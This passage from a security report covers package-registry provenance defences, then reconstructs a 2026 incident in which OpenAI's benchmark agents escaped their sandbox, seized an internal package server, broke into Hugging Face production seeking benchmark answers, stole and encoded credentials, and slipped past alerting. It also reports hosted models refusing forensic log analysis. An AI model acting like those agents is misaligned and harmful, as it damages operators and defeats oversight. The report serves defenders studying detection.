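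The count of 17 flagged releases may be too high. The reconstruction assumes that the malicious releases carried no evidence, and in two of the five incidents that is at least partly inferred. Future attackers may also adapt. Santos-Grueiro judged that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule with the access they already had.

In a census of npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, 289 of 1,654 attacked packages (17.5%) had earlier evidence to compare with. Two campaigns supplied about half of those 289, and without them the share is 9.3%. When Santos-Grueiro resampled whole incidents instead of packages, the 95% interval was 6.5% to 43.9%. The rule would flag at most 12% of the 4,229 malicious versions.

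Wider use of trusted publishing should raise these shares. Three of the samples contain only packages that release fairly regularly. In those samples, 51.4% of popular npm packages already had keyless-signed provenance, compared with 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Of the 188 npm and PyPI packages that had adopted it, only 19 later published a stable release without it.

More provenance won't help against an attacker who controls the project's own build workflow, because releases made through that workflow have the usual evidence. The census includes 119 versions released this way, from 46 packages, and the rule flags none of them. According to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the malicious releases of the caching library keyv in August 2026 also had valid provenance. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026)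 reports a weakness in trusted publishing itself that put packages at risk without any theft of credentials. GitHub has since shipped fixes.

### Why a manual fix and an attack can look identical

Many projects maintain an old version of their software alongside the current one. When they find a security flaw, they fix the current version first and then adapt the fix for the old one, which is called backporting. The old version often has no automated release workflow, so a maintainer uploads the backport by hand.

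semver 6.3.1 is a fix of this kind. In June 2023, the project fixed a flaw in version 7.5.2 and published it with provenance. A maintainer backported the fix in July and uploaded it without provenance. pnpm compares releases in order of publication, so it measures 6.3.1 against the 7.x releases and rejects it as a "possible package takeover". More than three years later, 6.3.1 is still the newest 6.x release, so the block affects every package that needs one. Publishing the fix again through a trusted publisher would probably remove most of the popular failures.

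pnpm could compare each release only with others on the same maintenance line, such as 6.x with 6.x. A user asked for this after pnpm blocked semver, and a pnpm maintainer replied that a thief with a stolen token can publish on any line. The axios attacker did exactly that. The project had set up trusted publishing for 1.x but still used a long-lived token for 0.x. As a result, the maintainers' 0.30.3 and the attacker's 0.30.4 came from the same account, with no provenance. A rule that accepts the first also accepts the second.

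The two axios records differed in one detail, the account's e-mail address. A rule that also compares addresses would flag both malicious releases, but would raise 17 more alerts across all of Santos-Grueiro's samples. Attackers can leave the address unchanged, so the rule would catch only careless ones.

Santos-Grueiro tested several ways of relaxing the rule. The table shows how many installs would still fail and how many of the 41 malicious releases the rule would still flag.

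| Version of the rule | Popular installs that fail, of 1,000 | Recently updated installs that fail, of 997 | Malicious releases flagged, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with every earlier release | 16 | 76 | 17 |
| Compare only within a maintenance line | At least 2 | At least 31 | 14 |
| Skip releases more than 30 days old | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| Skip releases more than 7 days old | 0 | 12 | 16 |

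Skipping old releases looks like the best option here, because every release behind the popular failures was more than 600 days old. This works only if someone would have found and removed any malicious release by then. In the census, only 48% of the malicious versions that the rule flags had an advisory within a week, and 78% within 30 days. Advisories often appear after a release has been removed, so these figures may overstate the risk of skipping old releases.

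A person reviewing a blocked release can use information that the rule ignores. In April 2026, the uuid project backported one fix to three old release lines, uploading 13.0.1 by hand and the other two releases through its trusted publisher. pnpm blocks only 13.0.1, but a reviewer could see that the project published the same fix through its trusted publisher minutes later. The project published the fix again through the trusted publisher five days later. aube's guidance recommends comparing the suspect release's publisher, source tag and contents with those of the last trusted release.

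Registries can make it clearer whether a maintainer intended a release. On npm, maintainers can now require someone to approve each release with a second factor before it becomes public, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends this even for releases from trusted workflows. Since September 2026, a package can also have several trusted publishers. Before that, some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that a single workflow couldn't handle.

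Registries can also refuse some uploads. Disallowing tokens for the attacked packages would have blocked the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 from hijacked accounts. To counter hijacking, GitHub began in June 2026 to make high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of e-mail address. The axios attacker changed the account's e-mail address before publishing, so this rule would probably have delayed the attack.

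### Pinning the signer's identity

A stricter check, called an identity pin, records who signed earlier releases and raises an alert when the signer changes. For a keyless signature, the signer's full identity in the certificate is the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag that the workflow ran from.

The tag causes most of the false alarms. Many projects create a new tag for each release, such as v2.1 and v2.2, so the full identity changes every time even though the workflow stays the same. Santos-Grueiro found that a pin on the full identity raised at least one alert for 125 of the 165 packages with two or more keyless-signed releases (75.8%). Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 23 packages (13.9%). GitHub's own verification tool ignores them by default, so its users would see far fewer false alarms than the 75.8% figure suggests.

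These pins would have caught none of the 41 malicious releases, because none had a keyless signature and the pins ignore releases without one. Pins on the publisher's account name do little better, because a thief who takes over an account publishes under that account's name. A pin that accepted any account that had published the package before missed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher Santos-Grueiro could identify.

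Signer pins would be more useful if combined with a rule against missing signatures. The rule would catch a thief who bypasses the build workflow, and the pin would catch one who signs from a different repository. For this purpose, Santos-Grueiro suggests pinning the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking the branch only for projects that release from separate maintenance branches.

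### Monitors that watch the signing log

Unlike outsiders, a project's owner can tell whether the team made a particular release. Sigstore's public log of signatures lets the owner check promptly. A monitor searches the log for new entries under the project's name and notifies the owner, who compares them with the releases the team made.

Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, built a system of this kind for container images. It signs each image, records the signature in Sigstore's log and lets a computer cluster run the image only after checking the signature, the signer and the log entry. If a thief uses an authorised identity, all these checks pass, so detection depends on the monitor.

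The delay also depends on how often the monitor checks the log. If it checks every T minutes and misuse is equally likely at any moment, it finds a new entry within T minutes of its appearance, and after T/2 minutes on average. Fotiou and colleagues report that entries typically took about 12 minutes to appear in the log, so an hourly check would find a misused signature after about 42 minutes on average and 72 at worst. They analysed these attacks only in theory and did not test how reliably people would recognise a suspicious entry.

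An hourly check may be too slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a malicious release from September 2026 that was published through the project's own workflow. Sigstore's log entry for the release identifies the attacker's commit, but the release was the package's latest version for less than 36 minutes. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, recommended an alert on changes to the settings that start a release workflow. That alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended.

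A signing-log monitor would have missed the axios attack because the attacker's releases had no provenance and so left no log entry. To catch such attacks, a project needs to compare the log with the registry's list of releases and investigate any release that appears in only one. It should also send alerts to several people, because an intruder may control one maintainer's accounts.

### What a waiting period costs

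The simplest defence in Santos-Grueiro's study is to wait before installing any new release, regardless of who published it. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. A seven-day wait would have kept out 40, and the removal time of the last one is unknown.

pnpm's policy flags all five of the releases that a one-day wait would have let through, so the two measures together would have stopped all 41. This is weaker evidence for the policy than it looks. The five releases come from eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, the two incidents in which Santos-Grueiro had to infer that provenance was missing.

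Package installers have adopted waiting periods quickly. npm added an optional one in early 2026, according to Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026), and pnpm now waits one day by default before installing a new release. However, pnpm will still install a release less than a day old if no older one meets the request, unless the user has set the waiting period explicitly. Some users also combine the waiting period badly with the no-downgrade check. Of 588 repositories that set both a waiting period and an age limit for that check, 157 stop checking releases by the time the waiting period ends, so the check covers only packages that are exempt from the wait.

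The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive late. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so users who wait may be in more danger after the fix is published than before. A day's delay hardly matters for a flaw that can only slow a program down, such as the one in semver, but it could matter a great deal for one that lets strangers take over a server. Santos-Grueiro measured the benefit of waiting but not the harm from late fixes, so the study can't be used to determine the best waiting period.

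Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days before proposing an ordinary update, but it proposes security updates immediately. This seems a sensible compromise, provided the exemption from the wait depends on a published advisory and not on the publisher's own description of a release as urgent.

Waiting to install a new release also works only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. Scanners like Socket's can find it without anyone installing it, because they check new packages as they appear. But some of StepSecurity's evidence about axios came from build machines that had installed the malicious release. If everyone waited a day, such evidence would arrive a day later, and malware that scanners miss might still be undetected when the wait ends.

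Registries can build a much shorter wait into publication. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan new releases before anyone could install them. The scan typically takes about five minutes. Socket flagged the dependency in the axios attack in six minutes, so a comparable scan at the registry might have stopped the attack while barely delaying other releases.

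### What model hubs record

Santos-Grueiro's results cover five package registries but no model hubs, which keep different records. The version history of a public Hub repository shows which account made each change and when. This can reveal changes by an unfamiliar account, but not by someone using a stolen token for the usual account.

Signed commits can help reveal a stolen access token. A publisher can sign changes with a personal key, and the Hub marks those it can verify. A thief who has stolen only the token lacks the key, so an unsigned change in a repository whose owner always signs would be suspicious for the same reason as axios 1.14.1. A defender also has to check whose key made the signature, because some platforms, including GitHub, sign changes made through their websites. Signing is optional, so this check works only for publishers who sign consistently.

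Model signing protects the finished model rather than each change to its repository. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model and signs a single list of the hashes, either with a permanent key or through Sigstore. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check who signed the list. Unlike an upload record, this check can expose weights that an intruder altered on the hub's own servers, as long as the user already knows who should have signed.

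The kind of provenance npm publishes is harder to produce for a model. npm accepts provenance only from supported cloud build services, which compile a package in minutes, whereas a university group may train a model for weeks on its own machines. A signature from the group shows that its members approved the weights, but not which code and data produced them.

aube's guidance warns that a private repository acting as a proxy or mirror may leave out a package's publishing evidence. A company using one could mistake a harmless release for a downgrade, or have no evidence to check, so its administrators need to confirm that the repository passes these records on.

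Many models also have a very short history. A publisher may upload the weights once and never change them, which leaves no earlier signatures to compare with but makes any later change easy to notice. Users can ask the Hub for the exact commit they have already checked. This protects them from a thief's later uploads, but they also miss the owner's fixes until someone reviews a newer commit.

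## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face found, and why not sooner?

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the July 2026 intrusion, and the company contained it before hearing from OpenAI, whose models were responsible. But the alert ranked too low to page the person on call, and the intruder spent about two and a half days inside production systems, most of it over a weekend.

The main source is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline the company published on 27 July, eleven days after its first disclosure. OpenAI, whose models broke in, published its own report in August. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the two companies involved, though the security company HiddenLayer collected some independently.

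### A weekend in production

The intruder was a group of AI agents running on OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the agents apparently went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. They got out of OpenAI's test environment, took over a machine that belonged to neither company, and worked from there. On Saturday 11 July, a malicious dataset gave them access to Hugging Face's production systems, and they used stolen credentials to spread.

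| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | The agents take the first action that investigators later recovered, outside Hugging Face |
| Saturday 11 July | They enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| Saturday, 19:53 | They gain full control of a production machine |
| Saturday, 21:23 | They join the company's internal network |
| Saturday, 22:43 | They obtain administrator rights in several clusters |
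| Sunday 12 July | They use stolen credentials on the internal network and reach source code |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | They take the last recovered action, after Hugging Face has cut their network access |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own models were responsible |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

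The times for the weekend come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a close reading of the timeline by the IT company noze. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the date of entry and notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording about the duration. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the part inside Hugging Face lasted only two and a half.

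OpenAI recognised the incident almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials found during an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) made its public statement the next day. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion itself, it might have learned of it only from that request, a week after it actually cut the agents' access.

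### When the first signal appeared and when a person saw it

The first signals of the intrusion may have come before the break-in. Rob Lee, writing for SANS, describes the agents' reconnaissance as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. noze reports a day of slow reconnaissance on Friday 10 July. If Lee means those probes, Hugging Face had its first signals a day before the agents entered production, but he may mean later probes inside the clusters. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* adds that Hugging Face's dataset software rejected an early attempt to misuse it, so there may have been a record of a failed attack before the first successful one.

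Someone at Hugging Face must have seen the case by Monday 13 July, when the team cut the agents' access. The disclosure of Thursday 16 July placed the detection earlier that week, which taken literally also means Monday, or Sunday if the week starts then. Neither Hatagale nor noze reports when the first alert came or when someone read it, so the delay between the two could have been anything from minutes to more than two days.

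Dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its detection, is therefore uncertain here. It was probably close to two and a half days if detection means that a person knew about the intrusion, but it may have been much shorter if a correct alert from software counts. Companies that report short dwell times don't always make clear which definition they use, and customers need the first to know how long an intruder could work undisturbed.

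At a conference in Helsinki in November, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf described what the team first noticed. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report of the talk, the team saw many simultaneous attempts. Some looked clumsy, but their number and the unusual way they ran in parallel soon led the team to rule out an ordinary human attacker. Wolf said up to 700 agents were cooperating.

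### Did correlation fail?

Secondary accounts of the timeline disagree about what went wrong. noze writes that several security tools produced signals, but that these were not correlated while the attack was running. Hatagale writes that the software did combine the signals into one case but failed to raise its severity and page the on-call team. Both agree that the severity was too low.

Hatagale's version fits the other evidence better. Hugging Face's first disclosure said that correlating signals had flagged the compromise, and one of the fixes it announced was to paging. noze may have merged two problems, because staff who aren't paged won't know about an attack even if the software has already correlated the signals. Correlation may still have been slow. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian-links' page of extracts from an early version of the timeline,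 includes Hugging Face's list of defensive priorities, one of which is detection that can quickly correlate activity across systems.

The two versions would lead other security teams to different fixes. A team whose tools don't correlate events needs shared identifiers in its logs and software that uses them, which may take months to build. If the problem is that alerts rank too low, a team can change the severity rule in an afternoon, but it will then get more calls at night.

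The case also gives little evidence of how much the language model contributed, because Hugging Face didn't separate the model's part from that of ordinary correlation. It shows that the two together can detect a noisy intrusion on a real hub. But Hugging Face gave no count of false alerts, so we don't know how many harmless cases looked just as serious that weekend.

### Why thousands of failures did not raise the alarm

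Most of what the agents tried didn't work. In the extracts on skybrian-links, Hugging Face says thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path while the agents kept switching to new paths. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total. An analyst who opened a few events at random would probably have found commands that achieved nothing.

Failed operations are evidence too. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Well-configured programs seldom try to read secrets they aren't allowed to, so a burst of refusals ought to be a fairly good sign of intrusion, provided the refusals are counted together.

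The formula that Canale used to add up risk in his simulation can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that each refusal has a weight of 0.05, that risk doesn't fade with time, and that the team pages someone at a risk of 0.9. If 45 refusals concern one account, its risk is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{45} \approx 0.90$$

and somebody's phone rings. If they concern nine accounts and machines, with five refusals each, every one of the nine has a risk of only about 0.23. The July agents used many short-lived environments and several stolen identities, so their signals would have been scattered like this unless the software could tell that they belonged together. Lowering the threshold would help, but a badly configured build service that repeats a forbidden request can produce 45 refusals in a minute, and it would wake people up far more often than an intruder would.

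Hatagale counts 181 enrolments of new devices on the company's internal network during the campaign, but noze describes 181 enrolled devices that the agents could reach. If Hatagale is right, new devices joined at an average of more than four an hour between Saturday evening and Monday afternoon, and a simple count of enrolments might have caught the intrusion. But the agents used a key intended for automated build machines, which may join and leave the network all the time, so the count would work only with a separate baseline for that key.

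The agents also held valid credentials, including some they had issued to themselves, so many of their actions would have looked authorised. Hatagale recommends flagging a valid token when it comes from an unexpected source. A company that records every token it issues could also search for tokens in use that it has no record of issuing.

Finally, the intrusion broke nothing. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. Hatagale reports that the agent sent potentially destructive cloud requests only in a test mode that changes nothing. A less careful intruder might have caused an outage, and outages usually trigger an alert to on-call staff.

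An earlier response would have made a difference. The agents gained full control of a machine at 19:53 on Saturday and administrator rights across clusters at 22:43. If an adequate alert existed by 19:53, paging someone then would have given the team almost three hours to stop the wider spread. A response at midnight would still have come before the last 5,022 recovered actions, which include most of the work on source code. Instead, the agents had administrator rights for up to 39 and a half hours.

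### How investigators rebuilt the intrusion

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The total covers the whole campaign from 9 July.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity, according to noze |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Slow reconnaissance |
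| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and onto the internal network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Much of this record comes from logs the agents left on the outside machine they worked from. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while it was stopping the intrusion. According to the timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators then matched the logged actions with platform records from the dataset-processing machines, the API and the production containers.

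Hugging Face's detectors could not have seen all 17,613 actions, because the agents took 4,914 of them, or 28%, on 9 and 10 July, before they entered production. The summary gives no count of the later actions that appear in both sets of logs, which would show how good the platform's own records were. Those records must have contained many traces, or there would have been nothing to match with the agents' logs. But the agents' logs supplied the order of events and the command behind each one, which platform logs often lack. In the laboratory attacks of Tan and colleagues, reconstruction failed on these two points.

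Hugging Face was lucky that the agents kept logs it could retrieve. Many intruders keep no log, or keep it where the victim can't get it. A team investigating a more careful intruder would have to rely on its own telemetry, and might reconstruct only a small part of what happened. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs, so the agents may have taken more actions than those logs record.

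Lee writes that the recovered logs were also cluttered with the agents' monologues and with pieces of benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Since investigators couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists invented log entries, parallel work and repeated actions among the signs of an AI attacker. These signs may be useful, but they come from a single incident.

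### What the first scan missed

To know which credentials to replace, the team had to find every secret the agents had read. A straightforward search of the logs missed most of them because the agents had split up, encrypted and compressed much of their data, so a stolen password or token didn't appear as readable text. After decoding the data, investigators found about four times as many secrets, most of them tokens, according to Hatagale.

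If the team had trusted the first search, it would have missed three of every four exposed secrets. The company also replaced other credentials as a precaution, a second safeguard that didn't require a complete search. The decoding depended on luck, because the agents had left the key in their own logs.

The same encoding would defeat a detector that searches outgoing traffic for anything resembling a password. noze adds that checking the destination's reputation wouldn't have helped either, because the agents communicated through ordinary public services with excellent reputations. A baseline of which production machines normally contact which services might have helped, provided those machines didn't already use the same public services.

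### The models that refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with models hosted on their providers' servers. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests. Hatagale and noze both identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hatagale writes that the models refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an exploit like launching one.

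The team switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own machines. The model decoded the hidden data, helped rebuild the sequence of events and listed the credentials that the agents had touched. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. Wolf said in Helsinki that companies can also quickly train an open model further for their own needs.

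The refusals happened after detection, so they don't explain the lost weekend. They are also understandable, because a hosted model receives the same commands whether an investigator or an attacker sends them, and a model that helped anyone who claimed to be investigating would help attackers too. Hugging Face wrote that its experience wasn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised having a capable local model tested and ready before an incident. Lee agrees, and argues that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute.

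The same thing could in principle happen during triage. Alerts about real attacks are the most likely to contain attack code, so a hosted model may refuse to process the alerts that matter most. When it does, the software around the model should send the alert to a person. A team can easily check this by including some real attack commands in its tests.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face and OpenAI have each published figures for the damage. The numbers of servers and code repositories in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The other figures come from Hugging Face's timeline, as reported in the accounts above.

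| Area | What the agents reached | What Hugging Face's checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Five datasets | No effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages |
| Customer records | Operational data about searches on the dataset server | No access to other customer records |
| Internal database | Permission to read it, which they used | No changes, and no bulk copying, on the machines examined |
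| Credentials | Many, including 136 keys in a single stored object | 84 refused operations on credential and key stores |
| Source code | Four private repositories downloaded, and permission to make changes | No unauthorised commits, branches or build workflows |
| Production servers | Their own code running on 41, with full control of at least one | Not stated as a count of clean servers |

Hatagale reports that the agents fully controlled eleven machines. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure of "at least one", but the two companies evidently counted from different evidence.

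An early version of the timeline described the five datasets as containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. On 30 July, Hugging Face replaced this with the weaker statement that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection.

The agents' permission to change source code was the most worrying finding for people outside Hugging Face, because an altered package or container image would have spread the intrusion to the company's users. The company checked its published packages and images by comparing their digests (hashes of the whole files) with the expected ones. Matching digests show that nobody swapped a finished file, as long as the agents couldn't alter the list of expected digests. They can't reveal a file that was already malicious when the build service produced it, because the expected digest would have been computed from the malicious file. The separate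 review of commits, branches and workflows covers that case.

The finding about the database is weaker because Hugging Face based it on network records from the machines it examined. Those records measure only the amount of data that left, so they can rule out that somebody copied the whole database, but not that somebody read a few valuable rows. The finding also covers only one database. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating it as proof that nothing left the company, and the four downloaded repositories show that some data did.

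noze noted in the summer that no outside investigator had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's August report has since provided a second one, and OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike on the investigation. Neither company is disinterested, but they would have different reasons to shade the story, and their accounts largely agree.

### What outsiders could see

The agents stored their files in public repositories on the Hub, so part of the intrusion was publicly visible. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses two of these repositories, which the company's monitoring had detected during the incident. A longer version of the analysis, *Dead drops in public* in SC Media, reports that the monitoring software listed 544 stored objects and retrieved 510 of them. They included source code for dozens of the agents' tools, the output of their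 commands, and stolen files with most of their contents intact.

The uploads began at 17:01 on Saturday 11 July and continued until 01:38 on Sunday. The agents spread furthest during these hours, which made up about 8% of the campaign's duration. The first upload came almost three hours before they gained full control of a production machine. The Hub therefore held public evidence of the intrusion while Hugging Face still had time to prevent most of the harm.

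HiddenLayer collected the objects automatically, so its staff may not have known at the time what they were. The intrusion would have been hard to detect from the uploads alone, because people upload strange compressed files to the Hub all day and an alert for each would be useless. Only Hugging Face had records of both uploads and workload events. Combining them would have made the uploads much more suspicious, for example if an account that was storing encoded files had also submitted a dataset that made a processing machine behave oddly.

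Anyone who found the public repositories could have copied the stolen files, as HiddenLayer did, so Hugging Face couldn't assume that only the agents had the secrets in those files.

### Which repairs concerned detection

Most of Hugging Face's repairs were preventive. The company closed the paths that the malicious dataset had used and set stricter rules for what may run on its clusters. These changes may also help detection a little, because a blocked attempt leaves a clear event that harmless programs rarely produce.

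The main fix to detection was faster paging for high-severity signals. This alone wouldn't have helped in July, because the alert didn't rank as high-severity, so the system also has to rank such cases higher. Hugging Face wrote that it had improved both detection and alerting, which may include a new ranking, but its disclosure gives no details or test results.

Hatagale suggests a way to test such changes. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays the campaign as an animation, showing representative commands in order. A security team could reproduce similar actions on its own test machines and note which one first sets off an alert. An alert at action 4,000 would be much better than one at action 11,000. The team would also have to run its usual harmless jobs through the same detectors, because a detector that fires on everything would catch the intrusion at the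 first action.

Hatagale also recommends alerts for activity too fast for a person to sustain. On a hub, these alerts would work only for credentials that belong to people. The agents averaged about five actions a minute on their busiest day, and a build service can easily exceed that in normal operation.

Lee prefers deception, such as planting canary tokens, which are fake credentials that raise an alert when anyone uses them. No legitimate program has a reason to use one, so the alert avoids most of the base-rate problem and can safely page someone at night. Agents that collect credentials in bulk and try them one after another seem especially likely to be caught this way. In July, a single canary among the 136 keys in that stored object might have been enough to reveal the intrusion, if the agents had tried it. Lee's argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements.

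By December, Hugging Face was also selling a monitoring service called Nightwatch to its Enterprise customers. In Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*, the company's head of product, Jeff Boudier, describes it as partly the result of lessons from July. Nightwatch monitors what a customer's employees do on the Hub and sends alerts to the customer's chat or incident software. In one published example, an account logs in from Paris, and eight minutes later somebody uses it from an address in Singapore to make a private dataset public. An outsider downloads the dataset four minutes after that. In the other example, a token is used from two suspicious addresses to view 60 private repositories and copy 22 of them before someone revokes it.

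These alerts are based on downloads and uses of tokens, which Hugging Face's customer audit log doesn't list. Customers who pay for Nightwatch can therefore learn of thefts they couldn't detect before. Both examples come from Hugging Face, which gave no false alarm rate with them. Boudier also said that the service costs extra because the constant monitoring uses enormous amounts of language-model processing. Nightwatch would have been of limited use against the July agents because it monitors customers' accounts, and the agents did most of their damage on Hugging Face's own servers.

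## What did the alerts show when a package repository inside OpenAI was taken over?

The first alert inside OpenAI came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but staff misinterpreted it. On 27 June they traced the activity to the right evaluation and let it continue. They did not discover that agents had taken over the company's package repository until after it failed under load. When agents took it over again in July, six days passed before the next alert.

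Most of the evidence comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. All times below are in UTC.

### One credential for many runs

OpenAI ran each evaluation task in its own container, with little or no access to the internet. The containers got software packages through the company's Artifactory proxy, and many of them were designed to log in to it with the same credential.

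Artifactory could log that the shared account had sent a request, but the account name didn't show which run had sent it. Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that separate runs appeared at the server as a single user.

A shared account also makes a per-user baseline nearly useless for finding a single misbehaving run. Suppose that 10,000 runs each make 20 requests an hour, or 200,000 in all. If the requests follow a Poisson distribution, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about 450. A run that makes 400 requests in an hour, 20 times its usual number, adds only 380 to the total, which is less than one standard deviation. If the run had its own credential, the increase would be immediately obvious. Checks for new behaviour are also less effective, because once one run has done something through the shared account, it is no longer new when other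 runs do it. The baseline could still reveal hundreds of runs misbehaving together, but the start of a large evaluation would also make the total jump.

Giving each run its own short-lived credential would make attribution easy, but a detector would have to compare each run with its peers. That might have worked in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that reviewers from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that communicated without permission, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most runs could therefore probably still have served as a comparison.

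OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, but parts of the server still accepted requests without a login. Wijk and colleagues matched server entries with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to determine which agent had done what. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions. The whole review took six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of language-model calls.

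### From the first warning to the link with Hugging Face

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees unauthorised communication between agents and unauthorised internet access | It describes no response | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects port scanning | Staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run need not stop | The agents kept control of Artifactory |
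| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails, and an alert follows the next day | Staff found the takeover and rebuilt the server | Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses its intrusion | It asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Nobody connected it with the evaluations |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual identity-related calls | Staff stopped the evaluation and investigated | They found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

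### Why the June alert changed nothing

On the evening of 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37. OpenAI mentions no alert about either account. This was probably the easiest chance to detect the intrusion that the company missed. A package proxy seldom needs a new administrator, so a rule that pages someone whenever one is added should produce few false alarms.

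The next day's alert was for port scanning, in which a program checks many network ports to find services that respond. The responders investigated properly and found that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation had done the scanning and were using Artifactory both to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. The most likely explanation is that port scanning looks normal in a test of hacking skills. But the test called for attacks on assigned targets, and the package server everyone used wasn't one of them. The responders had identified the source of the activity, but that didn't establish whether it was allowed. If they had checked Artifactory's list of administrators, they would also have seen two accounts created the night before.

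Willison's timeline of OpenAI's conference talk on 5 August does not include the June alert, which OpenAI described in the technical report three weeks later.

### What responders found after the outage

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50, nine days after the first administrator account was created. They found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories, changed settings, and plugins that could run commands on the server.

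OpenAI doesn't say whether this alert was about security or only the outage. According to its timeline, responders noticed the strange activity while restoring the server, which supports Horatau's view that the outage led to the real investigation. If so, a group of agents that didn't cause an outage might have kept control for longer.

The technical response was quick. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A new server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened. OpenAI also blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog.

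JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog doesn't identify the event. If it means the incident of 5 July, the count omits the nine days when the agents already controlled the server. A "fully patched" system is also protected only against flaws that someone has found, and the agents soon used others. JFrog adds that monitoring takes more effort on servers that customers host themselves. That is plausible, but JFrog has an interest in making this claim because it also sells the hosted alternative.

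The more serious mistake was to treat the takeover as a server problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the agents' communication or understand its significance. An internal team had seen it in late May, and the responders of 27 June had found it again. Their findings bore directly on whether a restart was safe, but didn't reach the people handling the incident.

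### The restart and the next two weeks

The earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, so the repairs had held for about three hours of renewed testing.

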